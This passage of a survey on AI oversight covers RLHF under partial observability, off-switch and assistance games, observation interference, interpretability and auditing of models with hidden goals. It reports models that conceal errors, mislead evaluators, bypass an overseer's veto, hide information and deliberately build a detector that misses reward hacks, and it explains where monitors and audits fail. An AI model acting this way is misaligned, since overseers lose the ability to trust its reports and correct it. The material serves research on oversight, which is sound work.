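which they call the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, unlimited comparisons determine the best policy even though the evaluator never sees the full state. Otherwise, no amount of further feedback of the same kind can settle the matter.

In the CUDA example, when the log reports a success, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant would have discarded an error. Suppose the evaluator considers both possibilities equally likely, and the true reward for a successful installation is 10 either way. A reward of 110 for success with error logging switched off and −90 for success with normal logging has the same average, so it fits every comparison as well as the true reward does. A model trained on that reward would learn to discard errors, even though the program had modeled the evaluator's belief perfectly.

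The NumPy example has no ambiguity because other logs supply the information missing from a silent log, which has two explanations. Comparing a visible failure with an empty log shows how much a failure lowers the return. Comparing this with a log where Python installs and NumPy fails shows how much Python is worth alone. The program can then calculate the return for one explanation of the silent log and use the evaluator's known belief to calculate the return for the other. Complete observability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for learning what the evaluator wants.

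Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator whose belief was given to the program. In each setting, they fitted a reward model to the choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, then computed the best policy for that reward, with r = 1 throughout. Within each setting, all ten training runs produced the same policy.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
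|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 50% concealed failure | Discards errors | Discards errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 90% concealed failure | Futile honest attempt | Stops (optimal) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 90% success | Stops | Default installation (optimal) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 10% success | Detailed logging | Default installation (optimal) |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, while modelling the overseer's belief gave the optimal policy in three. Modelling the belief failed in the first setting because many reward functions fit the comparisons, and the program learned one that favoured discarding errors. The same ambiguity exists in the second setting, where Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result to luck. The theory therefore guarantees only the other two successes, both in NumPy.

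These are toy problems with a handful of states and an evaluator who follows the formula. Nobody could write down B for a real person and a real computer, and B would differ between evaluators. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in B cause only small errors in the inferred return. With ambiguity, a program that models the evaluator's belief can do worse than one that ignores it. In one of their examples, some return functions that fit the comparisons lead to worse policies than the one that maximises J_obs.

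Knowing something about what the evaluator could want reduces the ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person who watches a robot hand press a button on a grid of four squares. The person looks at the grid from below, so some mirror-image positions look identical. A reward that favours pressing the button in one position and penalises the same act in its mirror image would fit all the feedback, but the person surely does not care which of the two positions it is. A program that considers only rewards that treat mirror images alike can infer the right one from the same observations.

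### Seeing the whole state without understanding it

If evaluators saw everything and interpreted it correctly, G_obs would equal G, and both failures would disappear. Complete observability guarantees only the first condition, because G_obs depends on what the evaluator comes to believe. If an evaluator has a complete log of ten thousand lines but reads only the last twenty and misses the error message, the feedback will be wrong in the same way as before.

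Lang and Forré therefore distinguish obstacles that better access removes from those that remain. For example, an evaluator who sees an entire attempted proof of a conjecture may still be unable to tell whether it is correct, and one who knows exactly what happened may still be unable to say how much they value it.

To include such cases, they replace beliefs about runs with beliefs about features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw. People form views about features like these, but they don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of states inside a computer. The true return of a run is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes it. The evaluator's feedback applies the same weights to the features they believe are present.

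In one example, an evaluator reads the complete code of four programs. Only one, which is valid, contains a security vulnerability, and the evaluator doesn't notice it. The feedback is therefore the same whatever the evaluator thinks of vulnerabilities. A reward function that rewards the model for adding them fits the feedback as well as the true one does, even though the evaluator saw every line of code and the program that infers the reward is given the evaluator's beliefs.

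A fifth program is also valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. As far as the evaluator knows, it differs from the program with the undetected flaw only in having a vulnerability. If the evaluator gives it −7 and the other program 3, a vulnerability must be worth −10 to them. The learning program can then penalise vulnerabilities everywhere, including in the code the evaluator misjudged. Evaluators do not have to catch every flaw, but they must catch some of each kind, and the learning program must be able to identify the ones they missed.

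Lang and Forré generalise this. The ambiguity disappears if one can write the true features of every possible run as a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believe they see in the observations. The program can also use a richer description instead of an exact copy of the evaluator's belief, provided that linear formulas convert that description into the evaluator's concepts and beliefs and that it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model might supply such a description, but they report no experiment.

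Their approach requires knowing which flaws the evaluator overlooks. That may be realistic when a developer plants known flaws in a sample of programs and records which ones reviewers find. It is much less realistic for a flaw that no person would recognise, because then there are no examples that the evaluator judges correctly. One could instead ask the model about such flaws, but this requires a way to tell whether its answers are true.

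Evaluators may also judge too early. *RLHS*, a 2025 paper on training with simulated hindsight, distinguishes partial observability from what it calls human misprediction. According to the paper, the theory of partial observation covers how useful a model is during the interaction but not what the user does afterwards. Someone who asks for advice on a used car might see everything the assistant read and did and still rate it highly, because the trouble with the car starts a month later. The user would need to wait a month to rate the advice accurately, since a better view of the assistant would not help.

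In Lang and colleagues' theory, what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment. This leaves out the reports that real assistants write about their own work. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that their savings are growing. When an evaluator relies on such reports, the agent can partly choose what the evaluator sees of the state.

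### Experiments on evaluators who see or know too little

The basic problem is older than language models. Lang and Forré recall a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. In two experiments from 2024, the evaluators were programs. One could not distinguish whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. The other did not observe a language model altering a file, so it treated the model's checklist as completed.

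*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied human evaluators who had limited time or competence to judge computer programs and answers to questions. After RLHF, the models led these evaluators to overrate the models' work. The models are now old, but a control experiment remains useful because it helps identify the cause. In it, the researchers replaced the imperfect reward with a correct one, which rewarded the model only if its answer was right or its program passed every test.

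On the programming task, evaluators then became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. On the question task, the reward did not encourage the model to improve its explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the imperfect reward had taught the model to exploit human weaknesses. The control also shows that a correct reward does not necessarily make a model's work easier for people to check.

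A 2025 case looks more like ordinary professional work. As Li and colleagues describe it, MacDiarmid and colleagues asked a production language model to build a detector for reward hacking. The model wrote plausible instructions for the detector but deliberately designed them to miss subtle exploits. Even an evaluator who read all the instructions would have had to think of the missing exploits independently.

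Li and colleagues try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by adding two participants to training. The reward still comes from an evaluator who mainly sees the final outcome. A second language model, the monitor, reads the complete record of the agent's actions and writes a critique of any deception it finds. A verifier then checks the critique against the record. The monitor receives a reward if the critique is correct and a penalty if it is false or misses something. The agent receives a penalty for any deception the verifier confirms.

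The CUDA example suggests how large the penalty must be. In the first case above, discarding errors has an apparent average of 4.5, and logging them has an apparent average of 3.5. The installation fails half the time, so a penalty of more than 2 for each concealed failure would make the honest attempt better. This assumes that the monitor finds every concealed failure and that the verifier always agrees.

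Li and colleagues prove that the verifier doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. Suppose the monitor gains c for a correct critique and loses c for a wrong one. If the verifier's average score is never off by more than c/2, and the penalty still outweighs what the agent gains from deception, then in equilibrium the monitor reports honestly and the agent does not deceive.

The experiments used small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It also did better on success without deception, by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent, which is encouraging for overseers who expect to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

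The experiments do not show that the proof's conditions hold. The limit of c/2 applies to the worst case over every possible record and critique. The verifier in the experiments is a language model supported by some fixed checks, and nobody can test it on every record an agent might produce in an open-ended task.

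## When overseer and agent share a goal but not their information

An AI can want exactly what its overseer wants and still have a reason to bypass her veto or hide something from her, if each knows something the other does not. A better reward would not help, because the AI's payoff is already the same as hers.

Researchers model this case as an assistance game, in which a human overseer and an AI assistant receive the same payoff. Only the overseer knows how the payoff depends on outcomes, so the AI has to learn her preferences from her actions.

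Sharing a payoff can remove the incentive to conceal failures. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) returns to the CUDA installation, this time on a machine where logging is off by default. The installation works half the time. The overseer then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she does better not to run it, so the payoff is 0. With a log, she can run it only when the installation has succeeded, for an average payoff of 1/2. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas RLHF could train an assistant to discard error messages.

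### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an AI would let its overseer switch it off. The AI is considering an action worth U to the overseer. It can act without consulting her, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. She knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it.

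A rational overseer allows the action only if U is positive. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting therefore gains the AI

Δ = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)])

which is never negative. For example, suppose the AI thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 8, because the overseer will stop the action whenever it is harmful.

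An AI that is already certain of U gains nothing by waiting and will bypass an overseer who might stop a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. Developers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI that knows too little about what people want is not very useful.

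The overseer's decision is also the AI's only source of information about U in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this criticism and adds that deference depends on the AI's uncertainty being well calibrated.

### Bypassing a rational overseer

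The original game assumes that the overseer knows everything the AI does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an overseer wants to delete some files, and the AI has obtained code for doing so. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

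| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0, the overseer expects an average of −1 from running the code, so she vetoes it. On version 2.0 she expects 2, so she allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Under the best pair of policies, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The overseer still vetoes on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0, but now she is right both times, because the AI asks her only about modern code. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

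The overseer is perfectly rational, but the AI serves her interests by bypassing her, because she would have vetoed legacy code on the one version where it works. A penalty for bypassing the switch would make the AI wait, but it would reduce the payoff from 7/4 to 1. Even a first-best contract that enforced waiting would reduce the payoff in this way.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the overseer observes everything the AI observes, the AI can always wait without lowering the payoff. The overseer doesn't need complete observability, since there can be facts that neither of them knows. Conversely, if the AI observes everything the overseer observes, it never needs to wait.

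### Better information can reduce deference

Giving either side more informative observations never lowers the best attainable payoff. But Garber and colleagues show that an AI does not always defer more when its overseer learns more, or when the AI itself learns less.

In a variant of the file example, the versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 are equally likely, and so are two types of code, A and B. Both types gain 3 on version 2.0. On version 1.0, A gains 1 and B loses 5. On version 1.1, A loses 2 and B gains 3. If the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait, and she should allow the code only on version 2.0.

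Now suppose she sees the full number. She can now veto code B on version 1.0 and allow it on 1.1, which is an improvement. The same responses would be wrong for code A, which is good on 1.0 and bad on 1.1, so the AI runs code A without asking and waits for her response only with code B.

The second example is a bug-fixing assistant whose overseer is either a novice or an expert. An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs waits unless there are many. If it can no longer distinguish some from many, it waits only when there are few.

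| Change | Average payoff | How often the AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees the full version number | Rises from 1 to 4/3 | Falls from always to half the time |
| AI can't tell some bugs from many | Falls from 11/6 to 5/3 | Falls from 2/3 to 1/3 of the time |
| AI can tell the overseer the code type (original file example) | Rises from 7/4 to 2 | Rises from half the time to always |
| Overseer can tell the AI her version (original file example) | Rises from 7/4 to 2 | Falls from half the time to never, if the AI then decides alone |

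More communication can't lower the best attainable payoff either, but a channel that is too narrow can reduce deference. In another of their examples, the AI can make three findings. With no messages, it always waits. With two messages, it uses them to distinguish the two findings that would each mean a heavy loss on half of the possible systems. It acts alone on the third, where any loss is small. With three messages, it can report every finding and always waits again. (In the example as printed, always waiting does equally well with two messages, but slightly raising one payoff breaks the tie.) The third finding can be made arbitrarily common, so a single extra message can take the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the overseer fewer messages can also make the AI wait less.

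Better information changes the set of situations in which the overseer and the AI can arrange for the action to happen. The best new arrangement may require the AI to wait more or less than before, so how often the AI asks permission doesn't measure how well the arrangement serves the overseer.

### Hiding information to help

Emmons and colleagues study observation interference, a different way for an AI to keep control from its overseer. An action interferes if it gives the overseer a less informative observation than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons for a helpful AI to interfere.

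The AI may have to convey information that only it has. Suppose the overseer asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them, but only the AI can tell which versions are compatible with her other software. If it cannot send her a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She can then choose well by taking the list at face value.

The AI may also mislead the overseer to find out what she prefers. For example, she might be choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors (CPUs), when the AI will later have to choose for her between a CPU machine and one built around graphics processors (GPUs). If the AI makes one of the two computers look like a GPU machine, her choice will reveal which kind she prefers. She could tell the AI this without being misled, such as by picking the first computer to mean "GPU" and the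 second to mean "CPU", but they would first have to agree on this odd code, and she would have to follow it even if it meant picking the computer she liked less.

The third reason is that the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option. Emmons and colleagues assume that people err more often when the options are close in value, using the same kind of formula as RLHF. With β = 1, the overseer averages about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. With the manual, she errs less often when the better option is worth 7, but much more often when it is worth 1.

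| Why the AI interferes | Does communication remove the reason? | Does an overseer who plays optimally remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on what it knows | Yes, if the AI can send messages | No |
| To find out what she wants | Yes, if she can send messages | Yes |
| To make her decision easier | No | Yes |

The results on communication assume that messages take no time or effort and that both sides understand them. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even for assistants that can send text messages, because people need time to read them and sometimes misunderstand them.

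They also simulated an overseer choosing among five products, each with one attribute that she sees and one that the AI may see. The AI could hide products, which steered her away from them but also removed the information she had about them. When the AI had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. Hiding products became more beneficial as the AI knew more. When the overseer chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding all but one product, in effect choosing for her.

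### Why free information can seem to hurt

Free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, because she can ignore it. The CUDA list looks like a counterexample because hiding versions from the overseer improves her choice.

Here the overseer is not the only one with information. If she knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the short list which versions are compatible, which she could not do from the full list. The AI's policy as a whole therefore adds information, even though the individual action removes some. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI's policy as a whole does not interfere with what the overseer observes. The proof extends the argument about ignoring information. If a policy does interfere, a more informative one can replace it without changing the payoff, because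 the overseer can act as though she had received the less informative observation.

This also explains why an AI can interfere without deceiving the overseer. An overseer who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, although she may be less certain. Deceptive inflation, by contrast, depends on evaluators overestimating what the AI has done.

With two players, it also matters who has the information. Garber and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing two coins, where an action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. If the overseer sees one coin and the AI sees the other, they can average at most 3/4. If she learns only whether the coins match, and the AI learns nothing, they average 1, even though they have less information in total, because she knows what the decision depends on.

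More information can hurt when players have different goals. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives conditions under which every player would gain if they all had less information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that a well-informed AI can leave a defender worse off even when they share a goal, because an attacker who expects the AI's help changes strategy.

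### When the overseer does not play optimally

The reassuring results about payoffs apply to the best pair of policies, which real people may never find. Finding that pair is computationally hard even in the single-round off-switch game, and harder still in assistance games in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal policies over repeated interactions, but it assumes that the human is informed and the assistant is not. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies a building task in Minecraft. A standard training method produced an assistant that did not help a simulated person at all, while the paper's own method, which plans ahead, produced one that helped effectively.

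Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer who doesn't take the AI's policy into account, and so infers nothing from its decision to wait. Giving the AI more information still can't lower the payoff, but giving the overseer more can. For instance, she may learn that code usually crashes on her system and veto it, without realising that the AI would have switched itself off if this code were going to crash.

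The opposite mistake is to trust the AI too much. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that detects a collapsing shelf bracket its operator cannot see. A fast retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

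and would let the robot continue even if it asked. In this model the robot can only proceed or ask, and asking costs 100. Since asking would change nothing, it proceeds and probably topples the stack.

The operator would stop the robot if she understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard. The robot's goal can stay the same as long as they share an understanding of what its question means. Tong's partial analysis of repeated rounds suggests that she could learn this from the robot's earlier questions and from what happens when it proceeds.

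### When the payoff is not really shared

In the file example, bypassing the overseer is good for her because the payoffs in the table are exactly what she cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person wants. An AI that maximises an incomplete payoff function might run the legacy code for the same reason as before, doing damage that the payoffs omit and leaving her no chance to object.

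*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes ranking deference to the overseer above the task. The AI has five separate objectives, in order of priority: waiting for the overseer, keeping the off switch working, being truthful, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify bypassing the overseer, so the AI waits regardless of what either of them knows.

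In the file example, this rule alone would bring the payoff back down to 1. But Nayebi's AI can also send truthful messages, and its task objective gives it a reason to say which type of code it has found. If it does, the overseer can allow the code in exactly the two cases where it works, which raises the payoff to 2.

Nayebi also proves that an AI can defer properly and still do harm on average, for example if its overseer keeps approving bad actions. His guarantee that people benefit assumes that the overseer switches the AI off whenever she expects that to be better, and that switching it off is not harmful on average. The guarantee also depends on the AI learning the five objectives accurately, although small errors cause only a small chance of failure.

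## Full access to a model's internals and the problem of interpreting them

Nayebi's guarantee depends on whether the AI has learned the right objectives, which is a fact about its internal state. A developer can copy that state in full, which no employer can do with a worker's brain. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that this makes AI systems much easier to govern than people. They estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

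### The white-box dispute

Pope and Belrose called AI systems "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". They argued that if people could observe and modify everything in a brain, an algorithm could calculate which changes to its connections would produce the desired behaviour. Nobody can do that, so parents and societies influence children from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments. Children sometimes do the opposite to rebel. An AI developer, however, controls everything the system reads, can reset its memory after each experiment, and can change its connections directly.

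Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on in them. He thought people could probably close the gap in time, but he expected the same research to show how to make AI systems much more capable before it showed how to make them safe.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, asked both sides of the debate to stop saying "white box" and "black box", because different fields use the terms differently. He offered two statements that he hoped both sides could accept. The first is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why it doesn't answer "banana", whereas the designers of an aircraft could soon explain why it tends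 to pitch left in thin air. The second is that a developer can look at every weight and activation in a model and adjust all the weights automatically, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain.

Pope replied that Soares had completely misunderstood the point, which was about white-box optimisation and had almost nothing to do with understanding a model. White-box optimisation means adjusting a model's weights directly, and Pope said it works even if the person doing it has no idea how the model functions. Belrose told Byrnes much the same, contrasting white-box optimisation with "carrot-and-stick incentives".

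### Adjusting a model and understanding it

So access to a model's internals offers two separate benefits, and an overseer can have one without the other. To adjust a model, a training program computes a loss, L, which measures how far the model's output is from the output the developer wants. It then calculates how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight w a small step in the direction that reduces L:

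w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. It can adjust billions of weights at once, and nobody needs to know what any of them does.

A model with only two weights is enough to show what gradient descent can miss. Suppose the model prices repairs, and its output is

price = w₁ · x + w₂ · z

where x is the number of hours the job takes, and z is 1 if the customer is insured and 0 if not. If no training example involves an insured customer, z is always 0 and so is ∂L/∂w₂. Training will find the right hourly rate, w₁, but will leave w₂ at whatever value it started with. If that value is 200, the model will overcharge its first insured customer by 200. Someone who reads the weights could discover this beforehand, but only if they know that z stands for insurance. In a real model, nobody has labelled z.

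Pope and Belrose argued that secret plans would not survive in a real model because gradient descent would repurpose the circuits behind them to improve performance directly. This is plausible if training puts those circuits to some other use, which it could not do with w₂ in the example. Byrnes objected that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He guessed that brains adjust desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, and that some future AI systems will too. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to overwrite every secret desire.

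The AI researcher Samuel Marks, commenting on Byrnes's post, agreed that white-box access is an advantage but worried that developers would use it to optimise how good a model's work looks to evaluators, rather than how good it is. He also imagined a model that knows its evaluators have a thumbs-up button. If the evaluators pressed it in training exactly when they were happy, a model that cares about the button would score the same as one that cares about the people. Gradient descent would favour neither, unless one is easier for the model to learn. The overseer has to understand something about the models' internals to tell them apart before they behave differently.

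A record of a model's internals can also go out of date. Byrnes expects future systems to keep changing their own weights as they work, in which case a test of last month's weights might not apply to today's. Belrose suggested in response that the test include letting the system learn in various environments. That would show the developer what kinds of change to expect, though it can't cover everything a system might learn over several years of deployment.

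### Why a complete record can leave goals open

An overseer could know exactly what an agent would do in every possible situation and still not know what the agent wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for machines that try to learn people's preferences by watching them. The argument applies equally to a person trying to learn a machine's preferences.

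Call the agent's complete behaviour its policy, π, and its goals a reward function, R. A planner, p, turns goals into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill and all its mistakes. A pair of goals and planner fits the behaviour if

p(R) = π

For any goals, some planner produces the policy π from them, because one possible planner produces π no matter what the goals are.

Suppose a contractor replaces the pump in every house he visits, and always earns more by doing so. All of these accounts fit:

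| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| To earn as much as possible | Competently |
| To save his customers money | He misdiagnoses every fault |
| Nothing | He replaces pumps whatever he wants |
| To replace pumps | He does whatever satisfies him most at that moment |
| Not to replace pumps | He does whatever satisfies him least at that moment |

Watching him in more houses would not help. The ambiguity that Lang and colleagues found comes partly from what evaluators cannot see, but in this case everything is visible.

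The last three accounts look absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the planner. Applying the planner to the goals reproduces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. The three absurd accounts consist of little more than π with a line or two of code added, so they are about as simple as any account can be. A sensible account, with particular goals and particular human failings, takes more code.

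Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even determine whether the agent is for or against something. If the sign of the goals is reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever goals it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them semi-formal.

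They conclude that an observer has to assume something about the agent's goals or competence that cannot be learned from observation. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and usually agree on them. A homeowner, for example, assumes that a contractor who has handled a thousand pumps can recognize a worn one. It is harder to know which failings to assume in an AI model, which may solve a difficult math problem and then make a mistake no person would.

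The theorem is about behaviour, but the accounts in the table differ in what happens inside the contractor. Suppose the contractor were an AI model and an overseer found the activations that represent the profit on a pump. The overseer could copy the model, set those activations to zero in the copy and send it to a house. If the copy left the old pump alone, the overseer could rule out the account in which the contractor replaces pumps regardless of his goals. An intervention like this can show what the planner would do with different goals, while observation alone shows only what it does with the agent's actual goals.

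But this works only if the overseer has found the right activations and interpreted them correctly. If those activations represented the pump's condition, the same result would suggest that the contractor was honest but had poor eyesight. With internal access, an overseer can assume less about the agent's competence but must assume more about what its activations mean.

### The diamond in the vault

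One could try training a program to interpret the activations. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained in 2021 why this is difficult, and called the task "eliciting latent knowledge".

In their example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Part of the system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video still looks perfect. But a good predictor would have to keep track of the thief and the picture to get the video right, so its activations probably represent somewhere that the diamond is gone.

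The overseer trains a second program, the reporter, to read the activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" The training examples must be cases where people know the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of them correctly. The first translates what the predictor has represented. The second predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two agree whenever the person would be right, which includes every training example, but they disagree about the thief with the picture, which is the kind of case the overseer built the reporter for.

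The reporter can already read every activation, so more access would not help. The difficulty is the one Lang and colleagues describe for RLHF, where training favours whatever looks right to the evaluator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to train a reporter, and for each one described a situation in which it might still produce the wrong kind of reporter. But they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and one that fails this standard could still work on most real models.

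Full access may not be enough even for a determined auditor, because cryptographers have shown that in certain kinds of model, someone can plant behaviour that no feasible examination of the weights would reveal.

### Reading activations

At each layer of a language model, and for each word or part of a word (a token), the activations form a list of several thousand numbers. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a set of coefficients a that separates the two. For a new list of activations h, the probe computes

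score = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

and flags the case if the score exceeds a threshold.

A probe takes little enough compute to run all the time, but it needs labelled examples, so it has the same weakness as the reporter in the vault. If people recognised all the lies in the training examples, the probe may have learned to detect lies in general or only what people recognise as a lie. It may also respond to something irrelevant. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test in which probes exposed one model that was hiding its abilities but also raised false alarms about models that were not. The auditors at first classified only one model in five correctly.

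Other tools don't require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each list of activations down into a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model describe it. Many features are active almost everywhere and reveal little. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore rank them by

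score(f) = (average activation of f) · log(1/d_f)

where d_f is the share of all text in which feature f is active. A feature active in one token out of 10,000 counts four times as much as an equally strong feature active in one out of ten.

The logit lens is a simpler method. A language model chooses its next token by multiplying its final activations by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from a middle layer to show which token the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

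Cywiński and colleagues illustrate both tools with a model they trained to treat its user as a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. When asked directly, the model said it didn't know, but during this denial both the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder picked up strong signals of female gender in the middle layers. The researchers say they chose these examples for clarity, so the readings are not usually this clear.

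### Auditors with and without internal access

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and his colleagues later tested whether auditors can find a goal that a model conceals. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training, and then to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result favours fuller access, but it comes from a single model and a single unsuccessful team, and it doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

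Cywiński and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction that it refuses to reveal. The third is the model whose secret is its user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model, because future auditors may also be less capable than the systems they examine. It was given a single exchange and had to guess the secret, either from the text alone or with extra information.

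In ordinary conversations, readings from the model's internals improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. As a check, the researchers took the same readings from the original model, before it had learned a secret. Those readings generally made no difference or misled the auditor, which suggests that the useful ones came from the secret.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, reading the model's internals helped less than two tricks that use only text. In the first, called prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and has the model continue. In the second, the model writes the user's next message, since it may have learned to be secretive only in its own role. These tricks exposed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. None of the methods worked well on the secret word in this comparison.

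Cywiński and colleagues explain that the internal readings did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations at that moment. The secret is still in the weights, which these tools do not read. An overseer can therefore have a complete record of what a model computed during a conversation without having a record of all the knowledge stored in its weights.

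In an earlier draft of the paper, internal access looked much better. The researchers had trained two of the three kinds of model only on conversations related to their secrets, which left traces of the secret throughout the activations. After they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the advantage on the secret word disappeared. When an auditing tool succeeds on a specially prepared model, the preparation may therefore be the reason.

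### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by varying how they trained the models. They gave each version of one language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests, or cheating on programming tests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder method, which only provides examples of good concealment, or a stricter one, which also penalises confessions. Applying the four combinations of training to each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

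The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and usually had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. It ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
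| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages, in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus prefilling, with many varied openings | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only text, and a second AI model writes the openings or conversations for them. When the auditor had to write these itself, the same three techniques succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than chat. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text continuation, the auditor never used it.

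Five of the tools read or changed the model's internals. Their average effect depended on how the models had learned to behave and to hide it:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five internal tools, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better |
| Example conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point different |
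| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse |
| Example conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse |

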